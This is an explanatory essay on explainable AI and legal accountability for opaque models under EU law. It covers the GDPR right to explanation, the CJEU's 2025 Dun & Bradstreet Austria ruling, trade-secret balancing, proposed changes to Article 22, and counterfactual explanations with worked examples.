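# Explainable AI and accountability for opaque models under European law

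## What explainable AI is for, and why opaque models strain accountability

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build, use or oversee the models, and to those whose loans, benefits or treatment depend on them. To build a model, developers give an algorithm a large set of past cases, such as loans with a record of who repaid, and the algorithm derives rules from them by finding which combinations of inputs go with which outcomes. These rules may predict outcomes well but still be unreadable to people.

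This matters legally because institutions have to answer for their decisions. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain automated decisions has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The person can also ask for a human to intervene, and can contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the quoted phrase in 2025, in a case about a refused phone contract.

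### From reasoning traces to deep learning

People wanted explanations from AI systems before the term "explainable AI" existed. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, helped doctors work out which bacteria were causing an infection and choose a drug. It was an expert system, which reached its conclusions through chains of if-then rules taken from specialists. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), MYCIN used the trace of these rules to explain why it was asking for a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion. Physicians ignored an expert system's advice unless it came with a rationale, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). A list of rules sometimes explained too little, and NEOMYCIN, a successor meant for teaching, added the problem-solving strategy behind the rules.

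Expert systems lost favour in the 1990s, largely because so much of what experts know is implicit and hard to turn into rules. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues on a system for small-unit military tactics. It attributes the term's popularity to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, which ran an explainable-AI programme from 2017 to 2021. By the time the programme began, deep learning had spread. A deep network passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights that no person chose. DARPA proposed three approaches: change the networks so that they learn features people can recognise, use models with a readable structure from the start, or fit a readable approximation to the finished model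 without looking inside it. The third departs furthest from MYCIN, whose trace was the computation itself, because the approximation is a second model and can misrepresent the first.

### One refused loan, opaque in three ways

People may be unable to follow a model because it is complex, because its workings are kept secret, or because they lack expertise. Jenna Burrell distinguished these three reasons in her 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one does not address the others.

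A bank might refuse a woman a loan and tell her only that "the system" turned her down, when it used a one-page points formula that it keeps confidential but could easily explain. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this shallow opacity and treats it as a matter of power, since one party has the reasons and withholds them. The remedy is disclosure to the applicant or, where the formula is a trade secret, to a court or regulator that can check it for her.

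Even if the bank published everything, including its source code and a table of coefficients, the material would mean little to a customer without training in statistics. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* that publishing an algorithm's code would not give most users an intelligible explanation. Such a customer needs a translation into plain language, or an adviser who can read the material for her.

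Finally, let the bank replace the formula with a network that combines several hundred inputs in ways its own engineers cannot trace. There is no readable rule left to disclose or translate. The bank has to use a simpler model, or apply some method that extracts an account of how the network behaves. Most of explainable AI is a response to this situation, which Müller calls standard opacity. (His "deep" opacity is a different matter: nobody can know in advance what some future analysis might extract from a set of data. That bears on consent and anonymity more than on a refused loan.)

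Real cases mix the three. If a bank buys a complex score from a company that keeps its workings secret, neither the loan officer nor the applicant can say which obstacle came first. There is also no clear line between readable and complex models. Biecek and Samek (2024) observe in *Position* that linear models and decision trees are reputed to be transparent, yet ten parameters are enough to make a model hard to analyse, and real ones often have hundreds. "Opaque model" therefore covers any model whose route from input to output the people concerned cannot follow, whatever the cause.

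### What accountability requires besides an explanation

Most of this literature borrows its definition of accountability from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about EU governance, Mark Bovens wanted a test narrow enough to establish whether a given official or agency was accountable at all. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did. The forum can question that account and judge the actor on it, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

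In the loan case, the bank is the actor, and the forum might be a court, a data protection authority or an ombudsman. The explanation comes at the start, as part of the bank's account, and provides material for the questioning that follows. An explanation alone meets only part of the definition. If the bank writes to the applicant only as a courtesy, there is no obligation, and if she cannot reply to the letter, there is no questioning. Bovens's definition also requires the possibility of consequences, though the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot sanction anyone but still obtain redress. He does not count transparency alone as accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it. Under this definition, the applicant herself is a rather weak forum, but she becomes a stronger one to the extent that the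 law lets her question and contest the decision with the backing of an authority or court.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI as a chain that starts with a request for explanation and continues through response, debate, judgement and sanction to an update of the system. He argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, and notes that accounts of accountable AI often leave out the debate. Kun sometimes describes the AI itself as the agent, although the questions in his scheme are put to a responsible party. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, is firmer that the actors remain the humans who supply, adopt and use an algorithmic system. Her position is more workable for legal purposes, because fines can be imposed on a bank but not on a model.

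Opaque models strain each part of this relationship. A bank cannot explain a refusal if it does not know the reasons for it. A court that sees only a score cannot tell whether the refusal rested on lawful grounds, and without a finding of fault it is hard to impose consequences on anyone. Busuioc adds a difficulty specific to decisions that people make with a model's help. Someone has to account for how the model produced its output and also for how much weight the official gave it, which even a perfect explanation of the score would not show.

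*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the common view among followers of Bovens that explainability is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Explainability seems clearly insufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on what the forum wants the actor to justify.

### Explanation and justification

Müller argues that people who ask why an application was rejected want reasons that would make the decision right, as well as its cause. An explanation describes how or why a model produced an output, while a justification gives reasons why a decision is right or permitted. Suppose a bank truthfully tells a loan applicant that her score fell below the threshold because many people in her neighbourhood default on loans. This explains the refusal, but no amount of detail about the computation can establish whether the bank may hold her neighbours' defaults against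 her.

There can also be a justification without an explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" for the case that using a model at all is defensible, for everyone it may affect. Part of that case is moral and concerns whether the model is fair and whether the institution has legitimate authority to use it this way. Another part is about reliability, for which the usual evidence is a track record. Experts test the model on data not used to train it and measure its errors, which they can do without knowing how it works inside. A regulator could hold a bank to account for a poor error rate without explaining any individual refusal.

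Huang and Grote acknowledge limits to this evidence. It holds only if future applicants resemble the people in the test data, and models that did well in testing have failed in use because the population changed or because they relied on a misleading pattern. Good average performance is also weak evidence that the bank was right about a particular applicant, which is what she wants to know. Some philosophers hold that a justification has to give the reasons for the particular decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) also raises the possibility that decision makers and the people they decide about find different justifications useful.

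### Five aims, and why one explanation rarely serves them all

People want explanations so they can find errors in a model, test whether it is fair, help a professional oversee it, contest its results, or learn something new about the world from a model that predicts well. The literature has longer lists, but most entries fall under one of these purposes.

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations about how they use explanation tools, and found that the most common practical use was finding errors. Data scientists who did not yet use the tools hoped to learn why a model did badly on certain inputs, which inputs they could drop, and whether the data had drifted since launch. Financial firms wanted to check for instability, where a small change in an input produces a large jump in the output. In organisations that already used the tools, the main readers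 of explanations were the engineers who had built the models, followed by experts such as loan officers. Explanations seldom reached the people affected by the models. They often reflected accidental correlations and so clashed with what experts knew. Some took too long to compute, and others risked leaking private data. The interviews date from 2019 or before and cannot show what firms do now, but better software alone would not remove the obstacles they describe.

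Engineers and customers also want different things from an explanation. Biecek and Samek describe two cultures in the field. In one, researchers write for developers, who can cope with complexity and need an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did. In the other, they write for bank customers and patients, who need it to be simple. Simple explanations can be convincing without being faithful, as *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) explains using images. Viewers find a method convincing if it highlights the parts of a picture that a person would look at, whether or not the model relied on those parts. Researchers who tune their methods to such reactions can end up with explanations that people trust but that misdescribe the model.

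In fairness testing, an explanation that lists the most influential inputs may expose a suspicious one, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity, but it is much less likely to expose a badly chosen prediction target. Huang and Grote cite systems that used health costs to measure health needs, although costs may not adequately capture needs. An account of which inputs raised a patient's score could look sensible in such a system, because the fault lies in what the model predicts.

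The conflict that matters most for European law is between changing one's prospects and challenging a decision. Researchers call the first recourse: advice on what to do differently next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, argue that recourse presumes the decision was correct, while contesting it starts from the possibility that it was wrong. They make the difference exact by separating three decisions about the same person:

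- Write y = 1 if the applicant would in fact repay. The *normatively correct* decision is to lend exactly when y = 1.
- Nobody knows y in advance, so the bank accepts some risk and sets a threshold τ. The *epistemically correct* decision is to lend when p(x), the true probability of repayment for people with her features x, is above τ.
- The bank does not know p either. Its *actual* decision is to lend when the model's estimate p̂(x̃) is above τ, where x̃ stands for the features as the bank has recorded them.

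Suppose τ is 0.90. The applicant would repay, and people with her features do so 93 per cent of the time, but because a clerk entered her income wrongly, the model's estimate is only 0.85. The refusal is incorrect by both of the first two standards. A letter saying that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more income gives her a plan for next year. She may notice the mistake if the letter states the income on file, but a letter that mentioned her savings instead would not have revealed it.

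Freiesleben and colleagues go further and argue that common explanation methods can show only that a model errs somewhere among cases similar to a person's. Suppose an explanation indicates that the applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That may well be a fault in the model, but it does not establish that the model was wrong about her. To overturn the refusal on the bank's own principles, she would need other evidence: a false entry in her data, facts about her that the bank neglected and that outweigh the rest, or other equally well-supported models that disagree about her case. None of these is an explanation in the usual technical sense, and an explanation of a single model could contain almost nothing about the last two.

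### The main kinds of method

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by several criteria, three of which recur throughout the field.

An *inherently interpretable* model, such as a short table of points, is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. Post-hoc methods include feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to a particular output, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the inputs that would have led to a different output. Faithfulness is mainly a concern for post-hoc methods, because only their explanations can differ from how the model works.

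An explanation is *local* if it concerns one output and *global* if it describes the model's overall behaviour. An applicant usually asks for a local explanation, and an auditor looking for discrimination will want a global one too. *Model-specific* methods use a model's internal structure. *Model-agnostic* methods need only the ability to feed in inputs and observe outputs, so they can be used on a model whose internal structure is inaccessible.

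Researchers disagree about whether institutions should avoid post-hoc methods altogether. Busuioc recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models, because officials must be able to account for their decisions to citizens. Biecek and Samek reply, in effect, that calling a model transparent can wrongly suggest that it is correct and unbiased. They also doubt that any one method is best, because different methods measure different things. *GFGE* (2026) similarly makes the choice depend on the question, the available evidence and the consequences of a mistake. Busuioc's recommendation is still persuasive where a simple model predicts about as well as a complex one, because the bank or agency then gains little by giving up a readable rule.

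### Whom the European laws bind

Three EU laws govern most of the explanations that people in Europe can demand from such systems, and each assigns duties by role. The GDPR places them mainly on the *controller*, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed. The AI Act, as Hummel and colleagues explain, centres on *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and systems used for credit scoring and hiring.

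One company can hold several roles at once. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR for the applicants' data it feeds in. The seller is the provider under the AI Act. If the bank builds the model itself and uses it under its own name, it is also the provider.

| Law | Whom it binds | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controllers, and the processors that handle data on their behalf | Living people whose personal data they handle |
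| Consumer Credit Directive | Lenders and credit intermediaries, through each member state's national law | Consumers who seek or take out credit |
| AI Act | Chiefly providers and deployers of AI systems | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights a system could harm |

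## A refused phone contract: the Court of Justice defines the explanation owed

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer identified in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as unable to pay. CK tried to find out how the company had reached that result, and her case went through several Austrian courts before reaching the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU set out what explanation a person in her position can demand.

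### An order without content

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it owed her nothing more than it had already provided. It had told her a score and said it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that this did not let her understand how the score came about, and that the company had infringed the GDPR by failing to explain it or, at the very least, to give proper reasons for not doing so.

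That ruling became final, but the court had not specified what the company must hand over. CK asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the company comply. The city refused because it thought the company had already done enough, although CK had received nothing new since the ruling. She then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what Dun & Bradstreet owed her and appointed an expert to help. The expert's list of minimum information had four items:

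- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in one age band alike.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answers. This would require the company to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, specifies at least 25 comparable profiles, not anonymised. He was the case's Advocate General, an adviser who proposes a non-binding answer to the CJEU before it rules.

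### A good score and a refusal

The Vienna court had a particular reason to want a check. CK had been told that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal showed her as unable to afford even €10 a month. Richard de la Tour called this a manifest contradiction and thought it cast doubt on everything the company had told her.

Suppose a company tells a customer that it gives equal weight to her age, address and sex. It values each factor from 0 to 100, and she gets 90 for age, 30 for address and 90 for sex. With equal weights, her score would be (90 + 30 + 90) / 3 = 70. But the formula in use gives address a weight of 0.8 and the other two factors 0.1 each, so her score is 0.1 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 42. The company's explanation is short and easy to understand, but it is false, and if the phone operator turns away anyone below 50, it implies approval when the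 formula produces a refusal.

The comparison profiles would expose the error. Another customer with values of 50, 90 and 50 should score about 63 under equal weighting. If the company's records showed 82, the score the second formula gives, the company cannot have weighted the values equally.

This is the problem of faithfulness, and here it has legal consequences. CK has a right to contest the decision, but a letter that rates her highly gives her nothing to contest. If the letter named the wrong factor, she would waste her effort disputing that factor. The Vienna court feared that the right to information would become useless if controllers could give false answers that nobody could check. Unequal weights are one possible cause of the mismatch between the letter and the decision. Another possibility, which the CJEU considered separately, is that the company described one profile to CK and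 sold a different one to the phone operator.

### The wording of the GDPR

Several provisions bear on CK's request. The GDPR calls the person whose data a controller handles the "data subject".

| Provision | When it applies | Central wording |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Without any request, whether the controller collected the data from the person (Article 13) or elsewhere (Article 14) | "meaningful information about the logic involved", with the "significance" and "envisaged consequences" of the processing |
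| Article 15(1)(h) | When the person asks for access | The same words |
| Article 22(1) | When a decision has "legal effects" on the person or "similarly significantly affects" her | A right not to be subject to one "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" |
| Article 22(2) | As exceptions to Article 22(1) | The decision is "necessary" for a contract, "authorised" by law, or rests on "explicit consent" |
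| Article 22(3) | When the controller relies on a contract or on consent | Rights "to obtain human intervention", to express a "point of view" and "to contest the decision" |
| Recital 71 | As a guide to interpretation | Safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

Articles 13 to 15 require information about the logic of automated decisions "at least" where Article 22 covers them. Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the phone operator had refused CK a contract. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

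The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. Recitals form the preamble of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital alone does not create a right. For almost a decade, scholars disagreed about whether the articles themselves gave people a right to an explanation.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Richard de la Tour cites nine publications on the question in a footnote. One of the earliest, by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, circulated in 2016 and argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They read "meaningful information about the logic involved" together with the safeguards in Article 22. Their best argument was that information about a model's logic is of little use to a person unless it shows how the inputs relate to the predictions, for example which features count most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend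 loans to members of a minority. They concluded that the law would push researchers towards models that people can interpret.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision, and argued that the articles gave people only the first, which they called a "right to be informed". Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller collects or obtains data, usually before it has decided anything, so the information can hardly concern an individual result. Article 15 uses the same words and so presumably means the same thing. They also pointed out that an earlier draft had placed the right to an explanation among the binding safeguards, and that the legislators left it out of the final articles, apparently on purpose.

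Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered them in the same journal that year. They pointed out that a person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, when the logic involved can include the logic of her own case. They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated from explaining the decision, because anyone who knows how a deterministic model works, and which data went into it, can work out why it produced a given output. They took "meaningful" to mean meaningful to the person who asks, who usually has no technical training, and judged this by whether the information lets her use her rights.

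The drafting history is the strongest argument against the right, since legislators who wanted it could have left it in the articles. But they may have deleted it for several reasons, and the text they adopted still requires meaningful information. Selbst and Powles have the better argument on timing, because a person can request access at any point, and someone just refused a loan is unlikely to want a general description of credit scoring.

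Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale (2017) doubted that a right to an explanation would be an effective remedy. Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions with serious effects, and controllers can plead trade secrets. The explanations that computer scientists could then produce did not match what lawyers imagined. Even with a good explanation, individuals must pursue a large organisation themselves, and most lack the time and knowledge to do so. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people little more than a feeling of control. They put more hope in duties on the organisation, such as assessing the risks of a system before using it. Their objection still applies after the 2025 judgment because it does not depend on how a court reads Article 15.

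### How the judgment reaches a right to explanation

The CJEU started with the wording and compared the language versions, which are all equally binding. The Dutch word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" and the Romanian one to "relevant", while the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The English and German words can suggest both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. For the English "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles, and the Court included both ideas in its definition.

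The Court then considered the context of Article 15(1)(h). Article 12 requires controllers to communicate in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", and this duty extends to information about automated decisions. Finally, the Court considered the purpose of the right to information about the logic, which is mainly to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it. Those rights do not fully protect her if she cannot first understand the reasons for the decision. With the help of recital 71, the Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her.

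For decisions under Article 22, that settles the main point against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. The Court based the right on a binding article and used the recital only to interpret it, so the recital's weak status no longer mattered. The Court did not discuss the deleted draft. Its reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. Richard de la Tour had likewise urged a "functional" reading of the phrase.

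The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a specific result. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A leaflet on how credit scoring usually works would fall short, and so would a clear account of a formula that the company did not use.

The CJEU applied this to the contradiction in CK's file. If the information looked wrong because Dun & Bradstreet had never given her the profile it made for the phone operator, she could obtain that profile through her ordinary right of access to her data. But if the real profiling and the "equal weighting" calculation gave different results, the company also had to explain the difference and how it had obtained the real result. The Court left it to the Vienna judges to establish what had happened.

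### Why a formula is not enough

Much of the expert's list concerned the formula and its values, and the expert believed that CK could not understand her profile without them. The CJEU held that neither merely sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor describing every step in detail meets the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. In Burrell's terms, disclosure would remedy the opacity that comes from secrecy but not the opacity that comes from a lack of expertise.

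The Court also held that a model's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. The controller cannot just send the customer the algorithm and leave them to make sense of it. It has to find "simple ways" to convey the rationale or the criteria behind its decision, a phrase the Court took from guidelines by EU data protection authorities. The judgment does not forbid disclosing a formula. Richard de la Tour wrote that a controller may volunteer technical details if it adds an account that the person can understand. A table of points short enough to read might not count as a complex formula.

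The judgment's one concrete suggestion is that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and its designers developed the method with the GDPR in mind. The Court offered it as one possibility and left the national judges to decide whether it was adequate in CK's case.

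### Trade secrets

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to the Vienna court, Austria's Supreme Court regards profiling algorithms as trade secrets. As a rule, Austrian data protection law denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret.

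The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision. The rights to information and to secrecy must be balanced case by case, and a member state may not fix the result in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. According to recital 63 of the GDPR, the outcome "should not be a refusal to provide all information".

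This takes the decision about secrecy away from the party that benefits from it. In Bovens's terms, it also gives the case to a stronger forum than the applicant. An authority that holds both the formula and the comparison profiles could run the check the expert had in mind without showing CK anyone else's data. But the Vienna court recognised that a person who never sees the details may be unable to tell whether the explanation is accurate, and so unable to contest the decision. Richard de la Tour expected few such conflicts because, in his view, the person has no claim to the algorithm.

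Metikoš (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a Pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, argues that the balancing could hinder accountability and that secrecy should justify a refusal only in exceptional cases. CK's history supports the complaint about burden, since she won a final court ruling in 2019 and was still litigating over its content in 2025. How well the procedure works will depend on whether authorities examine the models they receive or accept the company's description of them.

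### How faithful, and how complete?

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for the person to determine that it is accurate. Richard de la Tour answered yes, and proposed that she must be able to verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU did not adopt this test. It confirmed that she can check whether her personal data are correct, but the data could all be correct while the account of how the company combined them is wrong. The judgment requires an explanation to be faithful, but the Court did not say how to measure faithfulness, how close an approximation has to come, or what evidence the recipient can demand.

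That gap matters most for post-hoc explanations. If a post-hoc method reproduces a model's outputs in 95 per cent of similar cases, the judgment can support either view on whether the controller has described the procedure "actually applied". It would be easier to conclude that the controller has not done so where the person's own case is among the other 5 per cent.

The judgment also leaves unsettled how complete the explanation must be. The Advocate General wanted it to cover the method, the criteria and their weighting, but the Court never states that the controller must give weights. At one point, the judgment's provisional English text requires only that the person understand "which" of her data the controller used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the case, adds "and how they have been used". The press release does not bind the Court, but its version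 fits the judgment better, since a bare list of data would not explain any procedure. A statement of how different data would have changed the result may also be incomplete, because it can mention one change that would have helped and omit several others. Palazzo discusses whether such counterfactuals explain enough for this purpose.

The ruling covers decisions within Article 22(1). It does not settle what "at least in those cases" implies for decisions in which a person plays a real part, though the separate right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act can apply to some of them. The Court also did not consider what follows if no available method can explain a model well enough. If complexity is no excuse, it would follow that a controller must not use such a model for decisions within Article 22(1), but the Court did not say so.

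### National courts and authorities

Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They found disputes over the scope of the right, the content of the explanation, and the balance with other interests. In an important set of cases on scope, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used Article 15(1)(h) to ask how the platforms' systems made decisions about them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of the requests but rejected one driver's. Dutch lawyers continued to debate whether the right extends to automated decisions outside Article 22.

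PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. A customer who is told only which data "may" have influenced a decision still does not know which data did. The same report describes a Finnish case in which a man asked why an automated system had rejected his loan application. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. This specific explanation gave him grounds to complain of discrimination on both counts, although he could not reasonably be expected to change either fact before applying again.

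Twelve days after the CJEU's judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian data protection authority, sent a circular to the trade association for financial services. It interpreted the ruling as setting a high standard, under which a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and the explanation has to address the individual's own case. Companies that invoke trade secrets must be ready to submit the material to the authority. The authority added that it could fine companies that withhold information or fail to cooperate, even if they did not realise they were breaking the law, provided they could not have been unaware that their conduct was unlawful.

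The Dutch authority gave more detail in draft guidance opened for comment in April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two levels of explanation. Organisations would always provide a general one, usually before any decision, covering the kinds of data they may use and the overall weight of the factors. On request, a person would get a specific one, with her own data, the weight of each factor in her case, and intermediate steps such as scores or categories. This is more than the CJEU spelled out, and it resembles its Advocate General's proposal. An organisation that limits an explanation to protect a trade secret would have to tell the person and give the reason, and a general worry about its business interests would not be enough.

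The draft also addresses the question that the CJEU did not. It uses "opaque" only for models in which many factors interact and no current technique can recover how inputs lead to outputs, a narrower group than the models that are opaque to a customer. According to PPC Land, the authority considers that no technique yet explains these models well enough for automated decisions, and wants organisations to establish before deployment whether they can meet their duty to explain. Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* (2026) reports that organisations using such models, including large neural networks, are unlikely to comply. The guidance is a draft, and a court might accept a rougher explanation. But if the authority kept to this position, organisations would have to consider the duty to explain when choosing a model, before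 anyone had asked for an explanation.

A survey the Dutch authority published in the same month gives some support to Edwards and Veale. Nearly two in five of the 1,480 residents surveyed did not know that they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision about them. People unaware of that right are unlikely to request an explanation in order to use it. The authority's demand that organisations plan for explanation while designing a system applies whether or not anyone asks for one.

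### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The right in Article 15 covers the decisions described in Article 22, so a change to Article 22 could affect it even if Article 15 stayed the same. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed such a change in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 22 would list the conditions under which controllers may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right "not to be subject" to them. The conditions would still be contract, legal authorisation and consent, but a controller could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

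The new structure would change less than it appears to because, as Richard de la Tour notes, the CJEU already reads Article 22(1) as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The change to the contract condition is more substantial. Someone in CK's position could currently argue that a person could easily have assessed a €10 contract, so full automation was unnecessary. The proposal would remove that argument but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

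The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, began revising the text early in 2026. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that the first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council produced a revised compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), in May and agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, which it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate the final text. Until they adopt one, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

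## Counterfactual explanations: a method designed around the GDPR

The counterfactual explanation that the CJEU suggested for CK was already familiar to computer scientists and lawyers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a bank that tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if her income had been £45,000.

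Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR created a right to an explanation. They still thought people should get one, and with Chris Russell they looked for a form of explanation that companies would have little reason to refuse. The three proposed that controllers provide counterfactuals on request, for favourable decisions as well as refusals, whether or not a human took part.

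Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed the method to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They argued that people can do all three without knowing how the model works inside. A counterfactual mentions only a few facts about the person that affected the output. It also reveals little about the model and nothing about other customers, so trade secrecy and privacy are weaker grounds for withholding it.

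The idea comes from philosophical work on knowledge. If someone would stop believing p if q were false, then q explains the belief, even if the belief is mistaken. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. It can be true that he would not have trusted her if she had a different birthday, even though astrology is no guide to honesty. Likewise, a counterfactual about a credit model can be true of the model whether or not the model is any good.

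### Searching for the smallest change

Developers train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the predictions fit. To find a counterfactual, they hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data. The search looks for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's actual data, and x′ is an altered version of them.
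- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she wants. The squared difference penalises an x′ that misses the target.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two sets of data, so the search prefers small changes.
- λ sets how heavily a miss counts against distance. The program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again, until the output is close enough to y′.

Suppose a bank calculates a score as 0.05 × income in thousands of euros + 0.4 × years at the current address − 3, and lends to anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant who earns €40,000 and moved in a year ago scores 2 + 0.4 − 3 = −0.6. She would get the loan if she earned €12,000 more or had lived at her address 1.5 years longer.

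It is not obvious which of these changes is smaller. In raw numbers, 1.5 is less than 12, but if the bank recorded income in tens of thousands, the comparison would be 1.5 against 1.2 and income would win. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature k by that feature's typical spread and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. If five applicants have lived at their addresses for 1, 3, 5, 8 and 20 years, the median is 5. Their distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 3 and 15, and the median of those distances is 3. The person with 20 years hardly affects this figure, whereas the standard deviation would be more than twice as large because of her. Let the spread of income be 10 (that is, €10,000) and the spread of years be 3:

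| Change that brings the score to 0 | Distance |
|---|---|
| €12,000 more income | 12 / 10 = 1.2 |
| €6,000 more income and 0.75 more years | 6 / 10 + 0.75 / 3 = 0.85 |
| 1.5 more years at the address | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 |

The search changes the years and not the income because adding up absolute differences tends to favour answers that change few features. Such answers are also easy to put in a letter. With λ = 1, the best answer is about 0.46 more years, for a score of −0.42. With λ = 10, it is 1.40 years, for a score of −0.04, and with λ = 100, it is 1.49 years. As λ grows, the answer approaches 1.5 years without reaching it, so a bank should round up before making any promise.

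The applicant never has to see the formula, but the bank needs access to its own model because fast searches for counterfactuals on neural networks use the same mathematical methods as training.

The choice of distance matters in practice too. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the search mostly changed the grade average, which has a much narrower range than the exam score, and one result had a grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, the search left the grade averages as they were and changed the exam scores.

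### Several answers, and who chooses among them

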